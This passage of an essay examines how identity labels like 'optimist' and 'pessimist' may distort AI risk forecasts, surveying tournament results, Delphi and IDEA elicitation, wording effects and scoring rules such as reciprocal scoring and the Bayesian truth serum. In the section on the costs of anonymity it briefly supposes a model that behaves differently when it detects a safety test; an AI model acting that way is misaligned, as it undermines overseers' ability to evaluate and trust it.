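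The three-year gap on AGI is much smaller than the experts' uncertainty. The median expert gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming that it arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, the dates are later. With an 80% chance of AGI this century, the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which for experts is around 2057.

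The panel also shows that superforecasters changed their minds. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the researchers asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at level 8 and agriculture is at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts. The gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months.

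Those averages include people whose forecasts moved in opposite directions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 15% of the participants raised their forecasts by more than one level and 11% lowered them by more than one. So although superforecasters as a group became more impressed by AI, a particular superforecaster may not have.

The revision is weak evidence that labels don't distort forecasts, because superforecasters moved against their reputation, and by more than experts did. But they started lower, so they had more room to rise. Being known as a superforecaster is also very different from being known personally as an AI skeptic. A superforecaster who raises a forecast may even live up to the label, since people expect good forecasters to update on new evidence.

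Calling superforecasters AI enthusiasts would be just as misleading. These questions were about the pace of progress and the size of its impact, not extinction, and expecting AGI sooner doesn't imply a particular view of its danger. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

### Which groups have been right

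Forecasters' reputations would be worth keeping up to date if they helped readers decide whom to believe. The institute's 2025 accuracy check of the 2022 tournament compares the probabilities that superforecasters and domain experts gave to four AI results that happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
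| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Yet domain experts weren't clearly better even on the Olympiad, to which they gave 8.6% and superforecasters gave 2.3%. Those forecasts would earn Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95, where lower is better and always answering 50% earns 0.25. All four results depended on language models improving quickly, so they aren't separate tests, and anyone who didn't expect that improvement was likely to do badly on all four.

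Superforecasters were more accurate than domain experts on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. The experts had also expected faster progress than superforecasters in AI, where it made their forecasts more accurate.

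This pattern shows why a general outlook is a poor guide to accuracy. Because the two fields had different experts, it doesn't show that any one person's optimism helped in one field and hurt in the other. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, the best and worst groups of tournament participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, and accuracy was unrelated to participants' views on long-term risks.

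Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing the right group would have. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants' forecasts. A reader who listens only to superforecasters, or only to experts, loses some of this benefit to choose between groups that were almost equally accurate.

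AI continued to beat expectations after the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI's benchmark results outpaced most panelists' near-term forecasts. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. This seems to be partly because many forecasters thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. A forecaster who was right about the technology could therefore have given a low forecast and looked like a skeptic.

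Some low forecasts on the Millennium Prize question are just as hard to interpret. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the problems by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers all gave similar answers, as did superforecasters and the public, so the question can't show much about which profession forecasts best. The answers differed mainly between individuals. A quarter of the experts gave 3% or less for 2027, while a tenth gave at least 44.5%. If the question resolves as "yes" for 2027, the first group's Brier scores will be about 0.94 or worse, and the second group's will be about 0.31 or better.

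Many of the low forecasters pointed out that nobody can receive the prize until at least two years after a solution is published, which they thought made 2027 almost impossible however good AI became. Such a forecaster could have expected AI to solve a problem within months and still have given 1%. Sorting people by their answers would have put this forecaster among the AI skeptics.

Experts who gave high forecasts also trusted different people from those who gave low ones. The high forecasters often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. The problem later turned out to be Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The low forecasters mostly ignored this statement or dismissed it as corporate talk, and one cited the president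 of the institute that awards the prizes, who said in June 2025 that AI was still very far from contributing anything serious. These people may have influenced the experts' forecasts, or the experts may have quoted whoever supported a number they already had in mind.

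## Anonymity, question order and wording

Some of the experts who gave low forecasts on the Millennium Prize question dismissed a statement by the head of Google DeepMind as corporate talk. They may have been right, but they were judging the speaker as well as the claim, and people can dismiss a known doomer or optimist just as quickly. Researchers can make such dismissals harder by hiding who gave which forecast. They can also keep camp labels away from an expert's own answer by choosing the order and wording of their questions carefully.

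### The Delphi method

In the Delphi method, experts learn from one another without meeting. A facilitator sends everyone the same questions, and each expert answers alone. The facilitator then sends back an anonymous summary of the answers, and the experts answer again, often for several rounds. An optimist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% might learn that the median is 5% and that a quarter of the panel gave 15% or more, but would not learn that most of the high answers came from safety researchers.

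Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed experiments that compared Delphi groups with other groups. In 12 studies, Delphi groups did better than the average of people's separate answers. They did worse in two and tied in two. Against groups that talked freely, they did better in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen about 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 5 to 1 about 22% of the time. The evidence that Delphi beats averaging is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that it beats free discussion is weak. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured methods.

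Hanea, Burgman and colleagues point out in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that Delphi panelists can also move closer together without becoming more accurate. They think feedback has to include people's reasons. A pessimist at 20% who learns only that the median is 5% may move towards it just to fit in. A pessimist who also sees the majority's reasons can judge whether they are sound.

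### IDEA, round by round

The IDEA protocol is a newer relative of Delphi, which Australian researchers developed after their government asked for help with decisions about biosecurity. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe the steps:

1. **First estimate.** About 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds research the questions and answer privately, under code names. They can consult anyone except each other.
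2. **Feedback.** The facilitator sends everyone a graph of the estimates, marked with the code names.
3. **Discussion.** The group compares evidence and clears up different readings of the question. The facilitator asks, for example, what could make the true answer unusually high or low. Nobody has to agree.
4. **Second estimate.** Everyone answers again, privately and anonymously.
5. **Aggregation.** An analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

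When estimating a probability, participants give the lowest plausible figure first, then the highest, then their best guess. People who start with a best guess tend to anchor on it and set limits too close to it. The facilitator also tries to hold back background data until the discussion, because people anchor on any numbers in it.

The ranges can show agreement that is hard to see when experts are labeled "optimist" or "pessimist". An optimist might give a range of 0.2% to 8% with a best guess of 1%, and a pessimist 3% to 30% with a best guess of 10%. Their best guesses differ by a factor of ten, but both find anything from 3% to 8% plausible.

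For a quantity such as a date, participants also state how confident they are that their range contains the answer. The analyst then converts all the ranges to the same confidence level, often 80%:

new lower limit = best guess − (best guess − lower limit) × 80 / stated confidence

The upper limit works the same way. If an expert's best guess for AGI is 2045, with 60% confidence that it will arrive between 2035 and 2070, the converted range is about 2032 to 2078. Participants can change the converted range in the next round if it doesn't match what they believe.

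IDEA gives up some of Delphi's anonymity because participants talk to each other. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues note that in ordinary meetings, people often have to reveal which estimate is theirs, which exposes them to pressure from dominant colleagues. Others avoid defending their estimate so that nobody can identify it. The secret second estimate is meant to solve this by allowing, for example, a well-known optimist to defend 1% in the discussion and then submit 4%.

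Researchers in other fields take the same precaution. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, written for people who run trials of rare-disease treatments, recommends anonymous charts so that seniority and reputation have less influence. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* kept scores anonymous in both rounds to avoid peer pressure.

### How much accuracy improves

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), 76 people in eight groups answered 14 questions about the near future of Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individuals' answers, and both improved in a second round. Of the 58 people who stayed for that round, 45 changed at least one estimate.

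One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, divers would see per two-minute tow behind a boat. One group's average fell from 10.16 in the first round to 0.32 in the second, and the true figure was 0.14. Only three people in the group changed their estimates. All but one had started at 0.50 or below, so a single answer must have caused nearly all of the error. It was probably a slip, since the reef study quotes a participant who wrote 60 by mistake and corrected it to 0.6 during the discussion. The improvement therefore probably came from catching a slip, which has little to do with bias.

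Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) report in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* that IDEA also performed well on world politics, against both a simple average of forecasts and a prediction market. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* reports that forecasters' answers became only modestly less independent after discussion, and that the groups' greater accuracy made up for the added risk of shared mistakes.

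None of these studies shows how much of the improvement came from anonymity. Participants also got feedback, reasons and a second chance to answer, any of which could have helped. Measuring the effect of anonymity would require running the same discussions with names shown to half the groups. Deutsch and Gerard came close to this in their experiment on judging lines, where a partition between students reduced conformity but left much of it.

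The gains may also be smaller for AI risk. AI experts are more likely than reef experts to have a reputation for pessimism to defend, and many AI risk questions will take longer to resolve than the reef questions, which had answers within months.

### What anonymity costs

Anonymity prevents readers from weighing a source's expertise. For example, a panelist might write that a company's newest model behaves differently when it detects a safety test. The claim deserves more weight if the panelist ran the tests than if they read about them online, but readers who see only a code name can't tell which is the case.

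Anonymity also protects readers from trusting the wrong person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one colleague's forecasts typically miss by 0.5 in log odds and another's by 1.5, and that their errors are unrelated. A reader could combine the two forecasts in three ways.

| What the reader does | Weight on the better forecaster | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Knows who is better | 90% | 0.47 |
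| Sees no names and weights them equally | 50% | 0.79 |
| Trusts the wrong colleague | 10% | 1.35 |

Hiding forecasters' names is worse than knowing whom to trust, but much better than confidently trusting the wrong people. Whether to hide them therefore depends on how well people can recognise good forecasters, and they seem to be bad at it. In their practical guide, Hemming and colleagues describe experience, publications and peer recommendations as very poor guides to how good someone's estimates are. In the reef study, participants' backgrounds also made no clear difference to their accuracy. The labels "optimist" and "pessimist" are probably even worse guides, since they describe a person's conclusions rather than their knowledge.

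Past accuracy on similar questions is a better guide than a label like "optimist" or "pessimist". Researchers can use it without revealing names by giving the most accurate people more weight in the final average. This won't work for forecasts about 2100, because nobody has a record of accuracy on such questions. For those, a facilitator could label a comment with its author's relevant experience, such as "has tested models at an AI company". That would tell readers more than "pessimist" does, though in a small field it might also reveal who the author is.

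Anonymous panels also depend heavily on the facilitator. According to OTexts' *The Delphi method*, the facilitator is responsible for passing on important information because the experts don't meet. A facilitator who summarises one set of comments as "the doomers' view" would bring back the labels that the method is supposed to remove.

### Probability first, outlook later

Even on an anonymous form, experts might give forecasts that fit a label if the researcher has just asked whether they are optimists or pessimists. In a podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger retells an interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. By Karger's account, a journalist asked Khan for the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and she said she had to be an optimist about this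 and so leaned towards a lower risk. When the journalist asked whether that meant zero, Khan answered, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%."

The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave extinction by 2100 a 3% chance. Khan, a self-described optimist, gave a figure of 15%, five times as high. Khan might have given an even higher number without first claiming to be an optimist, or might think of 15% as low. We can't tell from the interview, because the label came before the number.

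Researchers can avoid the problem by asking for the probability first and leaving all questions about outlook, worries and group membership until the end. This takes no extra work, and there is good reason to think that earlier questions affect later answers. In Falk and Zimmermann's donation experiment, students who had first answered a hypothetical question about donating went on to give less real money than those who hadn't.

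There is less evidence that reminding people of an identity changes what they do next. Two well-known experiments, one with the word "voter" and one with party logos, seemed to find large effects, but other researchers repeated both and could not reproduce either result. Deutsch and Gerard's students did conform much more after learning that they belonged to a group, but that group was also competing for a prize, so the reminder alone may not explain the increase. Asking about outlook last is therefore an easy precaution against an effect that may be small.

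In a monthly panel, a question about outlook can affect later forecasts even if it comes at the end of a survey. Panelists who answer it at the end of the June survey do so before giving any of their July probabilities. Researchers could ask such questions only in the final survey, or ask only a random part of the panel.

The order also affects the answers about outlook. Someone who has just written 15% may choose "pessimist" to be consistent. If respondents choose their labels this way, a finding that pessimists give higher probabilities is weak evidence that outlook affects forecasts.

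Analysts can instead form groups after the survey, without telling anyone. To avoid sorting people by the forecasts they want to explain, they can use answers to other questions, such as how quickly companies will adopt AI. Similarly, from the third year of a forecasting tournament, the IDEA researchers put the previous year's most accurate participants in a "super-group" whose members didn't know it was special. An organiser could also put people with high and low estimates of AI risk in every discussion group without telling them or appointing anyone to represent a side.

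A private first answer also lets researchers check how much forecasters disagreed before joining a group. In a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a participant in the 2022 tournament wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". In the first stage, when everyone forecast alone, the median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 0.5%, according to the interview with Karger. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%, so the gap had narrowed from about 2.5 to 2.1 in log odds. The teams can't have created the gap, although they may have stopped it from narrowing further.

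### Two numbers from one expert

Geoffrey Hinton has given both a personal impression of AI risk and a lower estimate that takes other people's opinions into account. Researchers could ask every expert for both, first with "What probability does your own reading of the evidence suggest?" and then with "What probability would you give after allowing for what others think?"

A single forecast can mix an expert's own judgment with borrowed opinions without anyone noticing. Karger describes an argument in the 2022 tournament where an expert based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster objected that this was just one philosopher's opinion. If ten experts had taken their number from that book, their average would look like agreement among ten people, although it reflected only one person's judgment. Asking for personal impressions would expose this, if people can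 tell which of their opinions are borrowed.

Asking for both numbers could also help distinguish differences in whom experts trust from other possible causes of the gap between camps. Suppose two experts each think the evidence suggests 5%, and each gives equal weight, in log odds, to this impression and to the views of colleagues they trust. One trusts safety researchers who say 20%, and the other trusts superforecasters who say 0.5%. Their first numbers will both be 5%, but their second numbers will be about 10% and 1.6%. This sixfold difference comes entirely from whom they trust, though someone who saw only the second numbers might blame the labels.

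The 2023 project suggests that this could happen, because the concerned group put much more weight on the views of well-known alignment researchers than the skeptics did. Researchers could reduce this difference by showing everyone the same anonymous forecasts and asking them to take those into account, rather than the views of "others" they choose themselves.

If the camps differ just as much in their first numbers, the method can't show why. They may honestly disagree about the evidence, or years of belonging to a camp may have changed how they read it. Many people will also struggle to say what they would believe if they had never talked to their colleagues. Once they write down one number, they may keep the second close to it to be consistent. Researchers could check for this by randomising which question comes first.

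### How much wording can change

Surveys of AI forecasts have used random assignment to measure some wording effects, which gives a baseline for judging the size of label effects. If a small change in a question can double an answer, a label effect of the same size would not be surprising, and a gap between two camps that answered different questions would mean very little.

In the best-known example, the 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close together. A journalist who saw only one of them would call AI researchers enthusiasts or skeptics depending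 on which it was.

Wording alone does not explain the 69-year gap. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case may have led them to give later dates, so question order may explain part of the gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, which also appeared in their 2016 and 2022 surveys.

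Asking about the same event in two ways gives a cleaner comparison. A random half of the respondents gave the probability that a milestone would arrive within certain numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The others gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second. This 17-year difference is bigger than the 13-year shift in the overall forecast between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

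To compare this with a label effect, suppose the chance of the event is the same every year. A 50% point 17 years away then implies a 56% chance within 20 years, and one 34 years away implies a 33% chance. These differ by about 0.9 in log odds. In the earlier model of labels, where people expect pessimists to say 20% and optimists 0.5%, a label would need a weight of about 0.23 to produce the same gap between two experts with the same belief.

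It isn't clear which format researchers should prefer. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares them using simulations and 1,147 participants. In the simulations, the second format, which fixes the probabilities and asks for quantities, required fewer questions to measure forecasters' skill. But a format that identifies skilled forecasters well could still push everyone's dates in one direction.

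Grace and colleagues also worded the question about extinction in three ways. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to extinction, or to a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, was 41%, 47% or 51%, depending on the wording. It was 47% for a general question about AI advances causing such an outcome, and 51% for a narrower one about humans' inability to control AI causing it. The narrower event can't be more likely than the general one, so its share should have been lower. The four-point difference could be chance, but the answers don't show the expected drop.

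Changes in wording don't always affect answers. When Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, they gave half of the respondents an extra example of such research, about biased AI systems. The extra example made no difference.

### One in thirty million

The largest wording effect was among members of the public. Alongside the 2022 tournament, researchers recruited several hundred people online, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. When the researchers asked the same people again for odds of "1 in X", and showed them eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities, the median fell to 1 in 30 million.

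The second answer is 600,000 times smaller than the first. In log odds, the change is about 13.3, more than twice the initial gap of 5.8 between the medians of the skeptical and concerned groups in the 2023 project.

The researchers changed both the format and the examples, so the format may not be responsible. Commenters on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about which mattered more. One thought that people associate percentages with everyday uncertainties such as elections, and odds with long shots such as lotteries. Another suspected that the examples, which included the chance of dying from lightning, mattered more, and suggested testing odds with more likely events, such as rolling a five with a die.

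A follow-up at least partly supports the second explanation. When the researchers removed the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger thinks these people may be bad at judging small probabilities, or may just want to say that the risk is very low. If they only mean "very low", their number depends mostly on which options the researcher offers.

Asking for odds instead of percentages could affect optimists' forecasts more than pessimists'. In an invented example, if the change moved skeptics from 0.1% to 1 in 100,000 but left the concerned group at 25%, the ratio between the camps would grow from 250 to 25,000 without anyone having learned anything about AI. When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute hadn't yet tried the test on superforecasters or experts.

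A member of the institute's staff guessed that experts would be less affected because most of them had already formed considered views. That seems likely, but a commenter replied that even a much weaker effect could be enormous. An effect a thousand times smaller than the one on the public would still divide an expert's estimate by 600.

### An experiment inside a panel

A forecasting panel could measure the effect of a camp label with one extra question. A randomly chosen half of the experts would answer "Are you closer to the AI optimists or the AI pessimists?" just before giving a probability of catastrophe. The other half would answer a neutral question first, such as what they studied at university, and get the camp question at the end. Both groups would answer the same questions, differing only in order.

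The number of experts needed depends on how widely their forecasts vary and how small an effect the organisers want to detect. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose that forecasts have a standard deviation of 2 in log odds, and that the camp question shifts them by 0.5, enough to move an expert from 5% to 8%. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect with the usual 5% significance test, a standard rule of thumb gives:

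number in each half = 16 × (standard deviation / effect)² = 16 × (2 / 0.5)² = 256

That is 512 experts, more than the 339 who started in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. But a panel already has everyone's earlier forecasts. If those correlate at 0.8 with the new ones, they account for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation. Only the remaining 36% can obscure the effect, so the organisers need only 256 × 0.36, or about 93, experts in each half.

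The earlier forecasts also solve a more serious problem. If the camp question pushes pessimists up and optimists down, the movements cancel out and the two halves will have the same average, however strong the effect is. The organisers should therefore record whether each expert was above or below the median in the earlier survey, and measure how far each expert moves away from the middle. Some experts with extreme forecasts will move back towards the middle anyway, but this will happen in both halves, so the comparison remains fair. With the same assumptions, about 93 experts in each half are still enough to detect an average outward movement of 0.5.

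The organisers shouldn't sort experts by their answers to the camp question, because where the question appears could affect which camp people choose. They should also include a forecast unrelated to the camps, such as next year's chip prices. If the camp question shifted that forecast as much as it shifted the probability of catastrophe, something other than the label would be responsible.

A panel of this size would miss small effects. Detecting a shift of 0.2 would take 576 experts in each half, even using the earlier forecasts. The organisers could recruit that many members of the public, but most of them don't belong to an AI camp, so a null result would be weak evidence about experts.

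If the experiment found no effect, it would show only that a one-minute reminder doesn't change forecasts much. Years of being known as a doomer could still affect them. To test whether an audience matters, the organisers could tell some experts, chosen at random, that their forecasts would be published under their names, and tell the others that only averages would be published. The organisers would have to keep both promises. Experts would have to agree in advance to either arrangement, which would probably put off some of those with the strongest reputations to protect.

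## Scoring, conditional questions and predictions of others' answers

Panel organisers could also pay experts for accuracy, so that anyone who adjusts a forecast to suit their camp expects to earn less. This works best on questions that will be answered within a year or two. For questions about 2100, organisers have to score forecasts against something other than the outcome, or ask about something else.

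### What shading a forecast costs

Suppose an expert believes there is a 5% chance of a serious AI accident next year but, being known as a pessimist, is tempted to say 20%. The expert can work out the average penalty for each answer under the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome:

- **Saying 5%:** 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475
- **Saying 20%:** 0.05 × 0.80² + 0.95 × 0.20² = 0.0700

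The expert should therefore say 5%. The extra penalty for saying 20% is 0.0225, the square of the difference between 0.05 and 0.20. The same formula holds for every belief and every answer, so forecasters always expect their best score from saying what they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

The formula also gives most people too little reason to report very small probabilities honestly when doing so would annoy their colleagues. If the organisers pay $100 minus $100 times the score, the pessimist loses $2.25 on average by saying 20%. A skeptic who believes 1% but says 0.1% loses less than a cent, although that answer is ten times too low.

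A logarithmic score works better for small probabilities. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Under this rule, shading adds an average of 0.094 to the pessimist's penalty and 0.014 to the skeptic's, about a seventh as much. Under the Brier score, the skeptic's increase is less than a two-hundredth of the pessimist's.

A contest that rewards only the top few encourages forecasters to distort their answers, even if it uses a proper scoring rule. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that forecasters may still do this without a cash prize for the top places if they can advertise a high rank. It suggests keeping the winners' names secret, though organisers might then have to offer more money. It also suggests paying a group according to its Brier score, so that members gain by sharing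 information. An optimist and a pessimist in the same group would then both earn more if they corrected each other's mistakes.

### Paying partisans to get facts right

The best evidence that payment can weaken group loyalty comes from American surveys about the economy. Supporters of the president's party usually report better economic conditions than its opponents do, even when the question has a correct answer. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested whether this gap would shrink if people had a reason to be accurate. They asked nationally representative samples in 2004 and 2008 about facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt.

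The researchers called an error congenial if it suited the respondent's party and uncongenial if it suited the other party. They measured bias by subtracting the percentage of uncongenial errors from the percentage of congenial ones. Bias was 11.5 points among partisans with no incentive and 6.1 points among those who earned $1 or $2 for each correct answer.

In 2008, a third group earned nothing extra but read a short statement that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could. The table shows the 2008 results.

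| | Congenial errors | Correct | Uncongenial errors | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 |
| $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 |
| Appeal for accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 |

The appeal reduced bias as much as the money did, but it barely changed the share of correct answers. People made fewer errors that favored their own party and more that favored the other one. Prior and colleagues had expected that some people who try to be accurate would overcorrect. A doomer who reads such an appeal might likewise lower a forecast because they suspect they are too gloomy in general, without making the forecast more accurate.

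The effect of the appeal is also uncertain, because the fall of 6.6 points has a standard error of 3.5 and its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. The effect of payment across both surveys is a little clearer, at 5.4 points with a standard error of 2.6. It is also more credible because Bullock and colleagues independently found, with different questions and samples, that payment cut the gap between the parties by slightly more than half.

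For a random half of the 2008 sample, the questions mentioned President Bush. This seemed to increase bias and halve the effect of the incentives, although chance could explain both changes. The result is still a reason to keep the names of camps out of forecasting questions. The incentives reduced bias only among people who knew a lot about politics. Without incentives these people were the most biased, and with incentives they were no more biased than anyone else. If AI experts resemble them, paying experts might reduce their bias too, because they have better information to draw on.

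### What the shrinking gap shows

Researchers agree that payment shrinks the gap, but the reason is less clear. Partisans may know the right answer but prefer to cheer for their side, in which case payment reveals a belief they already held. Or they may not know the answer and guess with a simple rule, such as "my party is in charge, so unemployment must be low". Payment would then make them think longer and drop the rule, and there would be no hidden belief to reveal.

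Prior and colleagues think both happen. Bullock and colleagues found some evidence of guessing in a second experiment, in which they also paid people for admitting that they didn't know. The gap between the parties shrank further, so some of the partisan answers must have come from people who knew that they didn't know. An AI expert with no real opinion about 2100 may similarly give their camp's usual number because they have to enter one. Organisers could easily let experts answer "I don't know".

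The part of the gap that remains when people are paid is also ambiguous, because it may reflect sincere beliefs or the payments may have been too small. Incentives reduced the gap between the parties by about 70% in an experiment on expected inflation, which is closer to AI forecasting because people were predicting the future.

There is also evidence that people act on partisan forecasts. Gerber and Huber found that after an election, supporters of the winning party expect a better economy and plan to spend more, and that consumption rises in areas where many of them live. People who were only cheering for their party would not spend more. By the same reasoning, an AI researcher who gives up a high salary to work on safety probably believes something close to the alarming number they state.

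Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes hope that scoring can make political factions less polarized, as well as make people report their beliefs honestly. Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018) quotes their argument that factions talk in stark alternatives, such as Trump either starting a ruinous trade war or saving factory workers. A tournament makes people turn such claims into probabilities and rewards them for updating, so in theory their views should converge. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, months of discussion changed few minds about AI. That result is discouraging, but it is not a fair test of the theory, because nobody could earn anything for being right about 2100.

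### Scoring a forecast that nobody can check

Paying experts for extinction forecasts only if humanity survives is worse than not paying them. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a firm that asks a forecaster how likely the firm is to go bankrupt. If the firm can pay only when it survives, the forecaster should report no risk. Likewise, an expert who believes the risk of extinction is 20% but cares only about the payment would forecast 0%, because 20% scores better than 0% only if humanity goes extinct, when the expert can't collect.

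Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters without waiting for the outcome. The organisers divide forecasters into two teams and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to research the question and answer honestly, a person's best guess about that median is also their best guess about the truth.

Karger and colleagues, who developed the method, describe how it can go wrong. In their example, three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero, copy a figure from a quick search, or do careful research. Once they settle on one of these, no forecaster gains by changing approach alone. Careful research is the only stable result if the others know that at least one forecaster always does it, and if everyone expects it to lead to the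 same number. The second condition is a problem for AI risk, where careful optimists and careful pessimists reach very different numbers.

Forecasters also have a reason to ignore evidence they think the other team has missed. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

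The main test of the method used questions whose answers would be known in less than a month, on subjects such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people to one of three conditions. In one, the five most accurate people won $100 each. In another, the prizes went to the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, the researchers drew the winners at random.

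The typical person in either scored group was almost 0.2 standard deviations more accurate than the typical person in the unscored group. The main measure showed no detectable difference between scoring people against reality and scoring them against the superforecasters. Scoring against reality did slightly better on another measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person considered possible.

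Lehmann points out that this departed slightly from the method's design. Participants were predicting people they probably thought were better forecasters than themselves, which gave them a stronger reason to look for the truth than if two ordinary groups had predicted each other. Experts may also respond differently, because they have more private knowledge to hold back and might be better at colluding.

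### A payment for stereotypes

In the mathematical model behind reciprocal scoring, forecasters care about both the truth and the prize, and they report a weighted average:

stated forecast = [α / (α + π)] × own estimate + [π / (α + π)] × forecast expected from the others

Here α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. The formula closely resembles the earlier model of labels, but it replaces the number people expect from the forecaster's own camp with the number the forecaster expects from another group.

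Suppose a pessimist believes the probability is 20% and gives the two parts equal weight. If the organisers ask this expert to match "superforecasters", whom the expert expects to say 0.5%, the stated forecast is about 10%. If they ask the expert to match "AI safety researchers", whom the expert expects to say 40%, it is 30%. The forecast roughly triples because the organisers named a different group, even though the expert's belief is the same.

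Any question about what "experts" or "superforecasters" will say carries some of this risk, even without a prize, because people have to picture the group before they can answer. Nobody appears to have measured how much this affects AI forecasts. A sensible precaution is to ask for the expert's own probability first. Organisers who want to use reciprocal scoring could also ask experts to predict the answers of a random half of their own panel, without telling them who is in it.

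### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts how everyone else will answer it. The prediction earns a reward for accuracy, and the answer itself earns

ln(share who gave the answer / share whom people predicted would give it)

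For example, organisers might ask a panel whether the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is above 10%. Suppose 40% of the panel say yes, but panellists typically predicted that 25% would. Each "yes" scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and each "no" scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22.

This encourages honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Someone who has become worried about AI can reasonably suspect that the same evidence has worried others, and that people who aren't worried will underestimate how many. They should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than respondents predict. The method could be useful in a camp where members keep their doubts to themselves, since a safety researcher with private doubts may guess that colleagues have more doubts than they admit.

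The argument assumes that everyone started with the same beliefs and differs only in the evidence they have seen since. AI camps seem to differ in much more than that, and Lehmann notes that people in other forecasting studies also often started from very different beliefs. The original version also needs many respondents and a fixed list of answers, so researchers can't use it to collect a probability directly.

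Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and concluded that the evidence for them is too sparse and weak to recommend them yet. Most are so complicated that participants can't see how an answer affects their pay. Researchers who test the truth serum therefore usually just tell people that they will earn the most by being honest. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it works well. In one experiment, people who were only asked to imagine donating said they would give away 77% of their earnings, while people whose donations were real gave 44%. A third group, who also only imagined donating but were told that honesty would earn them the most, said 47%.

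The promise that honesty is the best strategy is not strictly true, because it depends on other people being honest and on the theory's assumptions holding. Organisers who rely on it could lose the trust of experts, especially those who know some game theory.

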